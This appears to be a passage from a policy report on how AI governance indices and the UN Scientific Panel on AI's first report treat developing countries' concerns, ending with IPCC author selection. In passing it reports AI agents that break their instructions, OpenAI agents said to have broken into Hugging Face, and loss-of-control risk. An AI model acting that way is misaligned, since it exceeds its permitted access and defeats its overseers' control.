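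Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also has a chapter on responsible AI. Unlike GIRAI, which does not test models or assess companies, the chapter includes benchmarks of how safely models behave and an index of how open developers are. Three of its headings ("Bias and Unfair Discrimination", "Gender Equality" and "Cultural and Linguistic Diversity") are also topic names in GIRAI's first edition, so Stanford may well have used GIRAI's data. GIRAI takes its figures on AI investment from Stanford.

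Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, takes a third approach and measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Such an index might count a police force's facial recognition cameras as a sign of technical capability, while GIRAI could count them as misuse.

A second Chinese index, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University subtitled "Perspectives from the Global South and Capacity Building", also ranked China second after the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Loyalty to China may have influenced which measures the producers chose. But Stanford's results for research and models are fairly similar, so measures that give higher scores to countries with large AI sectors could explain most of China's high rank without any bias. By comparison, the South African team ranked its own country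 77th.

### Are laws on paper worth too much?

Adams and colleagues argue that governments have written enough principles and should now build institutions and pass binding rules. GIRAI's scoring only partly reflects this. A binding text earns one point more than a voluntary text of the same type. An independent oversight body and a training workshop each earn two points, even though Adams and colleagues complain that workshops are much more common. Training has been used to implement a policy in 70 countries, while 28 have set up an oversight body.

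A voluntary guideline that covers a topic fully and applies to all sectors gets 9 points out of 22. Three workshops raise that to 15, while the best possible binding law gets 16 if the government does nothing to implement it. If South Africa published one set of voluntary guidelines that fully covered all 17 topics and applied to everyone concerned, the formula would raise its score to about 48 and its rank from 77th to 37th, even if the government did nothing else.

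The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) mainly measures what governments have published and started. Adeleke and colleagues say that they do not assess whether these measures work or how AI affects people's rights.

GIRAI's scores also credit EU countries with the EU's AI Act and other binding EU rules on 10 of the 17 topics. EU law, mainly the AI Act, accounts for 51 of the 76 new cases of binding rules since the first edition, while developing countries account for nine. This is fair in the sense that EU law covers people in Latvia, but Latvia's 9th place reflects its own government's actions less than Brazil's 11th place reflects those of the Brazilian government.

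### Local researchers and what they can find

One of GIRAI's main strengths is that researchers who know a country's language and ministries will find documents that an outsider would miss, but the results depend on what a small number of people can find. Coverage also depends on recruitment, since the team chose countries where it had suitable researchers or partners. Denmark, Sweden, Russia and Iran are among the countries missing.

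The second edition no longer covers the activities of universities and companies, in order to reduce the researchers' workload. The team gave civil society a low weight, partly because the quality of the data varies between countries. As a result, South Africa's civil society score, the highest in Africa, does little to raise its overall score.

The deduction for misuse shows the problem most clearly. It depends on how many of seven kinds of misuse the researchers could document, and no country had more than four. The published scores imply that China and the Netherlands both lost the maximum of 10%, while Turkmenistan lost nothing. Without the deduction, the Netherlands would have ranked first instead of fifth. Dutch journalists, courts and campaigners can investigate their government and publish what they find, which is much harder in Turkmenistan. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this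 bias and concede that the deduction may not reflect how serious the misuse was.

I would keep the documented cases but remove the deduction from the score. A sourced list of cases is useful to anyone who studies government surveillance, whereas a 10% deduction makes the records of the Netherlands and China look similar.

### Northern money and the reward for adoption

Funding from rich countries could influence an index in several ways. The crudest would be to shield the funders from low scores, but this doesn't seem to have happened with GIRAI. Among its funders, the UK lost 7% of its score for misuse and Canada lost 4%. Canada ranked 25th, behind Uruguay and Chile.

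Donor influence over the basic approach is harder to rule out. GIRAI takes its principles from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI but its categories of misuse from the EU's AI Act, and its ten highest-ranked countries are all European. A team most concerned with affordable access to AI in poor countries would have chosen other indicators and probably produced a different ranking. Still, many people in developing countries also want protection from surveillance and unfair dismissal, so a focus on rights isn't evidence that donors dictated the approach.

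The larger risk may be losing funding. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American aid agency USAID helped pay for the first edition of the index (GIRAI). USAID isn't among the funders of the second edition. An index is most useful when its producers ask the same questions every few years, which is hard to do on short grants. Even with funding, GIRAI changed so much between editions that their overall scores aren't comparable.

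ILIA has a different weakness, which is that it increasingly treats adoption as progress, and adoption isn't always good for the people affected. Its first edition, in 2023, measured whether countries had what they needed for AI. The second moved towards adoption, and the third emphasises adoption and skills as "reliable indicators of the relative progress of economies", in the words of ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026). This emphasis makes sense for a ministry that worries about falling behind, but an index that rewards use would count a school's adoption of an ordinary chatbot as progress even if its students then did worse in tests, as in the Turkish experiment.

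The two approaches can produce very different results for the same country. Mexico came second in ILIA for data availability but 81st in GIRAI because it had few AI policies, so either result alone would be misleading.

### Regional reviews

An evidence review judges existing studies, so it is closer to a scientific assessment than an index is. Regional examples include the 2026 search for African evaluation projects by Adan and colleagues and Concordia AI's surveys of safety research in China. Both describe research on AI systems, which GIRAI leaves out. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces GIRAI, also runs an African Observatory on Responsible AI. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists producing evidence and shaping an African agenda for AI safety and security among the center's activities.

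Reviews and indices can correct each other. For example, GIRAI can show that a country has rules on AI in hiring, but only studies of employers and applicants can show whether the rules prevent discrimination. Where no such studies exist, an index may be the only comparable information about the country.

### What the Safety Report and the UN Panel could use

Two of the three indices are directly connected to the Safety Report, one through Zeng and the other through Álvaro Soto, a senior adviser to the report who coordinated the country profiles and methodology of the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). Zeng and Soto could have told the report's writers about their work, but this doesn't show that the writers used it as evidence.

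The indices are more relevant to the UN Panel than to the Safety Report. GIRAI does not assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its information on bias and privacy falls outside the scope of the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel has a broader mandate and could use GIRAI to describe what governments have done about human rights, jobs and children.

Simple counts would be more useful to the UN Panel than the rankings. For example, only 18% of countries require their governments to disclose the algorithms they use, and this figure doesn't depend on whether civil society makes up 10% or a third of the score. Adams and colleagues also prefer counts, because they say readers learn more from being told that 55 countries have a framework on children's rights than from an average score of 28.

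Some counts in the GIRAI report are inconsistent and need checking. It gives the number of governments with some commitment to responsible AI as 126 in a foreword and 128 in the main text, and the number of countries with independent oversight bodies as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The differences are small, and an assessor should be able to find the right figures in GIRAI's public dataset.

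## What developing countries ask the assessments to examine

Governments and institutions in developing countries mostly ask who gains from AI, who loses, and what their own people would need to build and check AI systems. African governments have also asked for research on misuse and war.

### Four sets of requests

The most detailed requests to the UN Panel come from the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run in Geneva. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, set out three priorities. (Danish is the author's full name as published.)

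- **Effects on economies and work:** how much value AI companies take from developing countries' data, who bears the costs of AI, and whether its profits come from replacing workers or from making them more productive.
- **Access and shared benefits:** how access to frontier models is changing, who pays for data centres, and whether existing schemes for sharing AI's benefits work.
- **Fragmented governance:** which forums discuss AI, who takes part, and where their rules overlap or conflict.

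These are Danish's views, and neither the South Centre nor its member governments have adopted them.

The Group of 77 and China made a shorter, more political statement when the Assembly appointed the UN Panel in February 2026. They wanted scientific assessments of AI's risks, opportunities and governance, and "impartial and evidence-based advice" on how to make access fair. In May, while governments were preparing for the Global Dialogue, the Group of 77 gave more detail, raising algorithmic bias, surveillance, the erosion of linguistic diversity and restrictions on technology exports.

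A week after the February statement, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit (2026). Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed its declaration, which covers skills, energy use, science, trust and wider access to AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". The endorsers ask very little of scientists. The closest they come to requesting research is to say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

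The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) predates the UN Panel and addresses its research requests to the African Union's own Commission. African governments asked for "African-led research" on the short-, medium- and long-term risks to people, labour markets and value systems. They also wanted a centre of excellence and a yearly conference on AI safety, and an expert group on peace and security. Peace and security is mostly outside the UN Panel's civilian mandate.

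The strategy acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking, and its own figures show this. It cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, "or 6%" of the continent's GDP. Both numbers can be right only if that GDP is $25 trillion, but it is closer to $3 trillion. Another figure, $110 billion to $220 billion a year, assumes that Africa would capture 5% of the total in a global forecast by McKinsey.

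### What a scientific assessment can answer

Most of the requests mix a question of fact with a demand. The table separates them for four subjects.

| Subject | Existing evidence can help to answer | Needs data that nobody seems to have collected | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which countries restrict the export of data? | How much do companies earn from one country's data? | The country of origin should keep most of the value |
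| Work | Which occupations are most exposed to AI? | How much have informal workers gained or lost? | Governments should compensate those who bear the costs |
| Access | Where are the AI chips, and which models can anyone download? | How long do buyers in poor countries wait for chips, and at what price? | Richer countries should transfer technology on fair terms |
| Governance | Which countries belong to which forums? | How often do their proposals reach the final text? | The UN should have the central role |

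A scientific panel can review the evidence in the second column and point out the gaps in the third. Its findings may strengthen or weaken a government's case on the fourth, but they can't settle it.

### Counting who takes part

Danish's request for a map of AI governance is fairly easy to meet, because researchers can look up which countries have joined which initiatives. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, on which Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan sat, did part of this work in 2024. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, sampled seven non-UN initiatives and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

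The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, repeated the figure and made it better known. The seven initiatives are the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

Elsewhere UNCTAD shortens this to 118 countries being "absent from major AI governance discussions", which is more than the count supports. The Advisory Body left out two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. A country could have helped negotiate the UNESCO text and still be counted among the 118. The choice of initiatives also determined the other result in advance, since the G7 has only seven member countries.

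The figure of 118 countries is also out of date. If the count covered the UN's 193 members, 75 had joined at least one initiative by 2024. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 15 of the other 118 have since joined something comparable. All UN members can also take part in the Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026.

Even a current count would show only who signed. Danish also asks whether these forums "adequately" represent the South's priorities. To answer that, researchers would have to compare countries' proposals with the final texts, and they would still disagree about what counts as adequate.

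### Putting a price on a country's data

Danish asks the UN Panel to determine the economic value that companies extract from the Global South's data, but gives no estimate. The public data needed to make one probably don't exist. An economist would have to know which data a company collected in, for example, Nigeria, and how much worse its products would be without them. She would then have to put a monetary value on that difference and subtract the value of what Nigerians received in return, such as free services. Companies rarely publish where their training data come from, and usually only they could compare models trained with and without a particular part of the data.

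The answer would also depend heavily on the method. Suppose a company makes a profit of $1 billion a year from a model, and 2% of the training text came from Nigeria. Dividing the profit in proportion to the text values the Nigerian data at $20 million. But if the company could have used other text and lost only $1 million in profit, measuring the data by that lost profit values them at $1 million, one-twentieth as much.

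Diplomats from the Group of 77 want governments to treat data as a resource for reaching development goals and not merely as a commodity. They call this idea "Data for Development". For example, health records that help a ministry plan its clinics may be worth far more to the country than any company would pay for them.

The UN Panel's members only review existing research, but they could explain which method suits which purpose and what companies would have to disclose. A government drafting a data law could use that explanation even without a dollar figure.

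### Technology transfer

The Group of 77's call for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms" is a policy position, and negotiators have to settle what is fair. A chipmaker that has spent billions on research and a ministry that can't afford its chips may agree about costs, prices and benefits but still disagree about fairness.

Research can still inform the negotiation. Economists could examine whether earlier transfer programmes left local engineers able to repair and adapt what they received. They could also measure how American limits on chip exports affect buyers in third countries, since the Group of 77 asked governments to look carefully at such restrictions. China has an interest in that study because the limits are mainly aimed at it, but a university in Nairobi might also want the results.

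Danish goes further and says that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should "advocate for" money and training so that developing countries can take part in AI forums. The Panel can't do that, because its mandate is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

### Where developing countries differ

The Group of 77 speaks for more than 130 governments, so its statements contain only what all of them can accept. Even so, members do not always follow the group's position. According to the UN's summary of the February vote, the group supported the list of experts, but two members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote in favour.

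Paraguay and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a week later. Uruguay, which has spoken for the group on AI throughout the year, has not endorsed it, and neither have South Africa and Nigeria. This doesn't prove that they objected, since a government may have had nobody in New Delhi with the authority to sign.

The same governments also take different positions in different forums. About 40 members of the Group of 77 endorsed the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Less than three months later, the group told the UN that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks". Much of the difference is probably because the declaration, unlike the group's statement, needed American support.

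India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia all belong to the group and endorsed the declaration, but they would probably want different things from an assessment.

India wants evidence about its own society. At the summit, UN Panel member Balaraman Ravindran said of AI's social effects that "all of these stories are coming to us from the west", according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). He wanted to know how AI affects Indian children and communities. Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, described a "techno-legal" approach, in which developers build legal requirements into a system's design. An assessment could usefully examine whether this works, though the question matters more to a country that builds its own systems than to one that imports them. India has also been more cautious than the rest of the group about asking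 the UN Panel for recommendations.

Brazil has put more weight on who writes the assessment, judging by its delegate's praise for Teresa Ludermir's appointment. It already has AI chips in the country, a large public AI budget and the highest rank outside Europe in the Global Index on Responsible AI, so it would probably learn more from studies of which rules and subsidies work than from another account of what poorer countries lack.

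The United Arab Emirates can pay for its own data centres, so access to American chips and the best models matters much more to it than the group's requests for affordable finance.

Ethiopia is one of the least developed countries, where even basics such as internet access can't be assumed. According to the African Union, only about half of Africans are online. Danish mentions "frugal" AI, meaning systems that need little computing power. Evidence on these systems would be directly useful in Ethiopia, as would tests of medical translation into Tigrinya. An assessment that concentrated on access to frontier chips could answer a question from the Global South but still be of little use to Ethiopia.

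### Do frontier risks crowd out present harms?

Many people describe development and frontier risks as competing priorities. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the New Delhi summit as "a decisive shift" away from theoretical hazards and toward spreading AI's benefits.

There is a good case that the rivalry is real, because an assessment has limited space, its authors have limited time, and a small finance ministry may have one official to read it. The topics that the Safety Report dropped in 2026, such as bias and privacy, already affect people in developing countries. UNCTAD adds pollution from mining for AI hardware, bad conditions in the factories that make it, and the strain on people who label data or moderate content. These workers and their neighbours are suffering harm now, whereas nobody knows whether an AI system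 will ever escape human control on a large scale. None of Danish's three priorities mentions loss of control or biological weapons.

Countries with little capacity to respond, such as those with few security specialists, are more exposed when people misuse AI. The UN Panel's members, 17 of whom come from Group of 77 countries, report that most countries depend on AI systems they can't build, inspect or audit. They also warn that AI may let novices commit fraud, break into computer systems or misuse biotechnology.

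African experts had made a similar argument in the African Union's strategy two years earlier. They warned of cyberattacks, scams, impersonation and threats to critical infrastructure, and urged governments to strengthen their defences. They took their list of threats from a British government paper on frontier AI, so they evidently didn't regard these risks as a distraction from development. Their reliance on that paper also suggests that they had little African research to cite.

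The same advance in AI can do more harm in a country with weaker defenses. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts to break into banks in each of two countries. The richer country stops 99 and the poorer one stops 90, so 1 attempt succeeds in the first and 10 in the second. If AI lets the criminals make five times as many attempts and each country stops the same share as before, 5 succeed in the richer country and 50 in the poorer one. That is an increase of 4 in the richer country and 40 in the poorer one.

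Real criminals don't divide their efforts equally, and rich countries have more money to steal and more systems to attack. That could offset much of the difference, and research on who suffers AI-assisted attacks would be better evidence than the calculation. The reply also fits some risks better than others. Uganda's government can act against fraud by training police or warning customers, but it can do very little about loss of control, which depends mostly on companies and governments in the United States and China. Coverage of loss of control does compete for pages with informal work or local languages.

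At the New Delhi session where Ravindran spoke, Yoshua Bengio answered that policymakers have to pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof. He compared it to climate tipping points, where past evidence can't establish that a particular one will occur. This is a good reason to cover loss of control, but it doesn't determine how much of a report the subject should fill.

Writers can reduce the conflict by asking who each frontier risk would harm and who could respond to it. Soumya Swaminathan, an Indian doctor and former chief scientist of the World Health Organization (WHO), told the session that some of the WHO's pandemic advice worked in rich countries but not in poor ones. Advice on AI could fail in the same way. For example, advice to have independent experts audit a model is close to useless in a country with no such experts.

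Governments may still notice only the findings they were looking for. At the Global Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the UN Panel's report confirmed many of its concerns. In its speech, the group cited the findings on concentrated computing power and unequal capacity, but not those on AI agents that violate their instructions.

India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. He supported model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. He also tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and called fair access to compute and data essential. The connection is practical as well as diplomatic,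 because an Indian institute that wanted to test a model's safeguards in Telugu would need much the same compute, data and trained staff as it would to build a useful product.

Vaishnaw's foreword doesn't bind his government, but it is probably a better guide to what the government thinks than the declaration from India's own summit later that month, which didn't mention risk. The foreword needed no other country's agreement, whereas India had to agree the declaration's wording with 89 others, including the United States and China.

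## The UN Panel's first report: did broader membership change the content?

Vaishnaw's foreword to the Safety Report links AI safety to inclusion, but the report leaves many questions of inclusion to other bodies. The UN Panel took up several of them in its preliminary report of July 2026, which covers farming, children's rights and the dependence of poorer countries on foreign technology. The difference between the reports comes mostly from what each body set out to do, and less from the Panel's 17 members from the Global South.

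### Different scopes

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to frontier risks because, they said, careful analysis is most useful where scientists understand least, and other bodies, including the UN Panel, could cover broader concerns. They used evidence published before December 2025, when Guterres had not yet proposed any members for the Panel, so they took its mandate into account but could not have known who would carry it out.

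The UN Panel had to cover opportunities as well as risks, and its report did so in about 35 pages of main text, compared with more than 130 in the Safety Report.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Same main finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capabilities | Fast but uneven progress, which tests measure poorly | Fast and possibly accelerating progress, which tests measure poorly | Yes |
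| Misuse | Sections on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons | Most detail on cyberattacks and persuasion; the extent of the biological risk is an evidence gap | Yes |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | No reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems; some agents already break instructions | Partly |
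| Employment | No overall effect so far; signs of weaker demand for early-career workers | A fall for young American workers; near-zero effects in Denmark | Yes |
| Languages | Weaker performance outside English | The same, plus weaker safeguards and dangerous errors in medical translation | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No section of its own | A section on market shares, dependence and democracy | Mostly UN Panel |
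| Health, education and agriculture | Short examples from health and education | A chapter with cases from Kenya, Rwanda and Türkiye | Mostly UN Panel |
| Children | Sexual abuse images, as one criminal use of AI | The same, plus children's rights, AI toys and chatbots | Partly |
| Environment | Outside the scope as a risk | Energy, water, minerals and electronic waste | UN Panel only |

The Safety Report also includes material that the UN Panel's report lacks, including a long chapter on how developers and governments can manage risks. Its forecasts are more careful too. It presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most mental work, and it says that experts disagree about which is most likely. The UN Panel's report describes a field moving towards "ultimately, self-improving systems" without giving a probability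 for that outcome.

A subject listed in the table may get only brief coverage. The Safety Report gives labour markets five pages, while the UN Panel's report covers them in an economy chapter of less than two pages, along with productivity, growth forecasts and market power. Health, education and agriculture share a two-page chapter in the Panel's report. A ministry of labour in a developing country might therefore learn more about jobs from the Safety Report, despite its narrower scope.

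### Agreement and disagreement

The two reports agree partly because they repeat the same evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times. One citation supports the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. This is one of the UN Panel's central messages, and it was already central to the Safety Report in February. The two bodies also share several people, including Bengio.

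Both reports also use the same study of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Bengio and colleagues say that this length has doubled about every seven months. The UN Panel, writing later, gives a doubling time of four to seven months. The change reflects newer data, and a panel with narrower membership would presumably have made it too.

Timing probably also explains why the UN Panel is more worried about cyberattacks. In April 2026, after the Safety Report appeared, Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The UN Panel describes these findings at length. They may also have shaped its members' view of loss of control, since the Panel doesn't repeat the Safety Report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for it.

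The two reports discuss AI's electricity use for different reasons. The Safety Report considers whether a power shortage could slow AI development. It estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and compares AI's projected electricity use in 2026 with that of Austria or Finland. The UN Panel discusses electricity as a burden on the environment, along with water use, greenhouse gases, mining and electronic waste, and says that the damage falls disproportionately on the Global South. But it gives no figures for electricity or water use, and it lists the lack of standard measurements among its evidence gaps. A government deciding whether to approve a data centre would need to consider the environmental harms raised by the UN Panel as well as the Safety Report's electricity figures.

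The UN Panel's first report adds most on market concentration. It finds that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making advanced AI, such as ASML in machines for printing the most advanced chips, TSMC in manufacturing those chips and Nvidia in designing AI chips. In both cloud computing and AI models that customers access over the internet, the three largest companies hold over 60% of the market. The report adds that if AI shifts income from workers to a few foreign companies, countries that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue.

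The Safety Report puts more weight on a trend in the opposite direction. Developers can now train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, which lets groups with modest resources build capable systems. The Safety Report adds that distillation needs an existing powerful model to copy, so it can't advance the frontier by itself. The two accounts are compatible, because a laboratory in Nairobi could get a good model cheaply this way and still have no influence over the American or Chinese model it copied.

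### What membership can and can't explain

The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, although none of its 30 writers had a listed employer in the Global South. A year later, a narrow team dropped these subjects because it had changed the report's scope. On this rough comparison, their return in the UN Panel's report doesn't show that a broader team was needed to raise them.

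The reports' coverage of languages supports the same conclusion. The 2026 Safety Report cites an evaluation in 83 languages, in which models did much worse in languages with little digital text or a non-Latin script. In another study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Both reports include an example about Ethiopia, although the UN Panel has an Ethiopian member and the Safety Report has no Ethiopian writer. A well-read team can find published research on a problem wherever its members come from.

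UN institutions are another explanation for the report's content. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, is the source of the most alarming figure about children, that 1.2 million of them in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The UN Panel also draws heavily on reports from UNESCO and the UN's human rights office, and staff from both supported the members as rapporteurs. With the same support, forty members from rich countries might well have found the same material.

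The effect of membership is clearer in the citations of members' own research. At least nine of the 40 members wrote or co-wrote works among the report's 386 references, and three of the nine come from the Global South: Tuka Alhanai, Bilal Mateen and Rita Orji. The UN Panel cites Orji's work when explaining how AI can tailor persuasion to an individual. The paper on language models in African languages and the study of Kenyan clinics are specific enough that panel membership probably helped get them cited.

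Broader membership also brought in weaker sources. The references include a consultancy's study of AI in Russian farming and two posts in Russian about the language models GigaChat and YandexGPT. A team in Oxford would probably have missed all three. But GigaChat comes from Sber, where the Russian member works, and a company's post about its own model shows that the model exists but is weak evidence for other claims about it.

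The report discusses state control of information, which might surprise readers who had heard the American warnings about authoritarian influence. The members cite a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. They add that governments have a growing incentive to use their control of the media to shape models' output. They also warn that AI lets governments monitor whole populations. All the members, including those from China and Russia, accepted this text.

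However, the report tends not to name countries. The passage on media control names none. The section on elections describes cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" that told voters to stay away from a primary, and only the references show that this was Joe Biden in New Hampshire. Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, is named only in a footnote to that section. Consensus among people from 37 countries may have encouraged this, or it may be how the UN writes. It spares the United States as well as China from being named, and it makes the report less useful to readers who want to know where something happened.

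The case that broader membership changed the content is strongest for particular examples and sources, and weak for the choice of subjects. Comparing the two reports can't isolate the effect of membership any further, because they also differ in mandate, length, date and staff. Drafts from the UN Panel's working groups could, because they would show who proposed a passage and what colleagues changed. The next two annual reports will be of limited help, since members serve until February 2029 and the authors and mandate should be much the same.

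### The South Centre's three requests

Danish's paper for the South Centre gives three criteria for relevance that don't depend on the Safety Report. The UN Panel partly met two of them and mostly missed the other.

- **Economies and work: mostly unmet.** The members say that the main unresolved question is who captures the gains from AI. They don't estimate what companies earn from developing countries' data, probably because the public figures don't exist, and they can't yet say whether AI will mainly replace workers or create new work. They list the full impact of the supply chain, including mining and data labelling, as a subject for further investigation.
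- **Access and shared benefits: partly met.** The report compares what outsiders can do with closed and open models. It also describes how developers limited their most capable cybersecurity models to selected organisations. On data centres, it projects that the largest American cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026, about three times as much as the rest of the world combined. It doesn't assess whether any existing scheme for sharing AI's benefits works.
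- **Fragmented governance: partly met.** The members name the main summits, standards bodies and industry groups and call each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They found more than 40 types of governance instrument, which rarely measure their own effects. They say that some national laws contradict each other but don't give an example.

The UN Panel also repeats UNCTAD's exaggerated claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The claim went into the report even though seventeen of the Panel's members are from the Global South and several of them probably know these forums well. People may check a number less carefully when it supports what they already believe.

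### Does the report encourage dependence on Northern companies?

One objection to the report is that it warns about concentration while promoting dependence on the same Northern firms, and two passages support this. The members suggest that "preferential API access and compute credits" could help local developers, which means cheaper use of models and chips that others own. They also say that wider access to compute would open new markets for suppliers, most of which are American.

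The objection looks too sweeping given the rest of the section. The members warn that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services can end up with AI that may not suit local needs and whose safeguards they don't control. They describe the power to withdraw compute as coercive. Their other suggestions include local infrastructure, regional safety institutes, and coalitions of countries that pool money, data and energy. They also favour open-weight models in one respect, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer can't revoke access.

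The objection is right about credits, though. Several of the African research projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on free credits from American companies, and no scheme renewed them automatically. Credits help a team finish one project but may make it more dependent on the company that provided them. Open-weight models reduce this dependence but do not remove it. A hospital in Accra can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it still relies on an American or Chinese company for a better version, and probably on Nvidia for the chip.

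The UN Panel could have compared credits, chips and doctorates by cost, by how long the benefits last and by who can withdraw them. Without that comparison, a minister can't tell from the report which of them to spend a limited budget on.

### Reactions and trust

Reactions to the report are weak evidence about whether the panel's broad membership made people trust the report. The Group of 77 told the Geneva dialogue in July that the report confirmed many of its concerns, but readers easily accept findings they already agree with. Fudan University published an article on the report within five days, which shows interest but not necessarily trust.

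A government accepting an unwelcome finding would be a better sign than praise at a conference. The report contains such a finding for China, whose companies publish many of the most widely used open models. The panel's members praise those models but also say that, after release, a developer has "almost none" of its ability to prevent misuse. It would be a good sign if Chinese officials cited that passage when they wrote rules on model releases.

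The United States objected to the UN Panel before the Panel had written anything, so the report's content could do little to change the American position, though some of it may have hardened that position. The members start from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. This is close to a recommendation in favour of the institution that appointed them. The United States accuses the UN of overreach, so it will notice this more readily than the presence of two Americans among the authors.

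Researchers' criticism suggests that drawing members from many countries isn't enough to make an assessment look independent. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN Panel had not explained its methods and gave too much weight to catastrophic risk. The panel could answer the first complaint by publishing how its members chose topics and sources, but not by adding members from more countries.

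Researchers could test the effect of membership more directly by giving officials in several countries the same two-page summary. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the authors came from 37 countries, and the other half that nearly all the authors worked in Europe and North America. Both groups would then say whether the findings were sound, relevant and fairly reached, and whether they would use them in advice to a minister. Because the text would be identical, any difference between the groups would come from the description of the authors. The summary should include a finding that some of the officials would dislike. Cash and colleagues warned that wider participation can also make readers suspect political influence, so the effect could be negative in some countries.

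When the UN Panel published its report on 1 July, Guterres described its science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government". The Panel's website offered the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. French serves many officials in West and Central Africa. Officials who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had just the summary, which omits the report's discussion of translation errors in Tigrinya, the studies from Rwanda and Kenya, and the list of evidence gaps. Much of the report's material on particular developing countries was therefore missing from the version that many of their officials could read.

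The UN Panel's later work will show more about its priorities. In July its members said they planned briefs on pressing issues as they arose, such as the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in courts and financial markets. Their first brief, in September, instead covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a reasonable choice after such a serious incident. But a panel that responds to events will often focus on American companies, regardless of its members' nationalities, because those companies build most of the frontier models.

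## Developing-country scientists in the climate and biodiversity assessments

The climate and biodiversity panels have a much longer record than the UN Panel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has chosen authors for seven rounds of reports since 1988, drawing more and more of them from developing countries. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 and gave each UN region the same number of seats on its expert panel.

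### How the IPCC finds its authors

Scientists need a nomination to write for the IPCC. They or someone else can submit their name to a national focal point, often the country's environment ministry or weather service. The focal point sends some of the names to the IPCC (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Organisations with observer status can also nominate people. The IPCC's Bureau, made up of its chair, its vice-chairs and the co-chairs of its three working groups, makes the final choice.

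For the seventh assessment, whose main reports should appear by 2029, the Bureau chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC. That is more than one in six, compared with one in 65 applicants to the UN Panel, but focal points had already dropped some candidates before the Bureau saw the list. A well-staffed ministry can advertise the call and help people apply, but in a small ministry the official responsible may have many other duties, and a good scientist may never hear about the call.

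Letting observer organisations nominate authors helps when a government won't cooperate. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in China and reportedly told federal scientists to stop working on the assessment. The United States still has 55 authors, second only to the United Kingdom's 59, presumably because observer organisations nominated many of them. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment but has only one in the seventh, listed as due to retire in April 2025.

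The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told candidates from developing countries that peer-reviewed publications on a chapter's subject were among the most important factors in selection. This criterion puts poorly funded researchers at a disadvantage, and the UN Panel's selection process probably does too.

### Who pays

The IPCC pays its authors no salary. Its trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, spends most of its money bringing people to meetings from developing countries and "economies in transition", which are mainly former communist states.

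Some of these people are government delegates, who approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The fund pays for 120 trips to each session of the full panel, at a standard 4,000 Swiss francs per trip, or 480,000 francs per session. In 2025 the IPCC considered paying for a second delegate from each country, which would double the cost. A second delegate would help because disputed sentences are often settled in several small groups at once, and one person can't attend them all.

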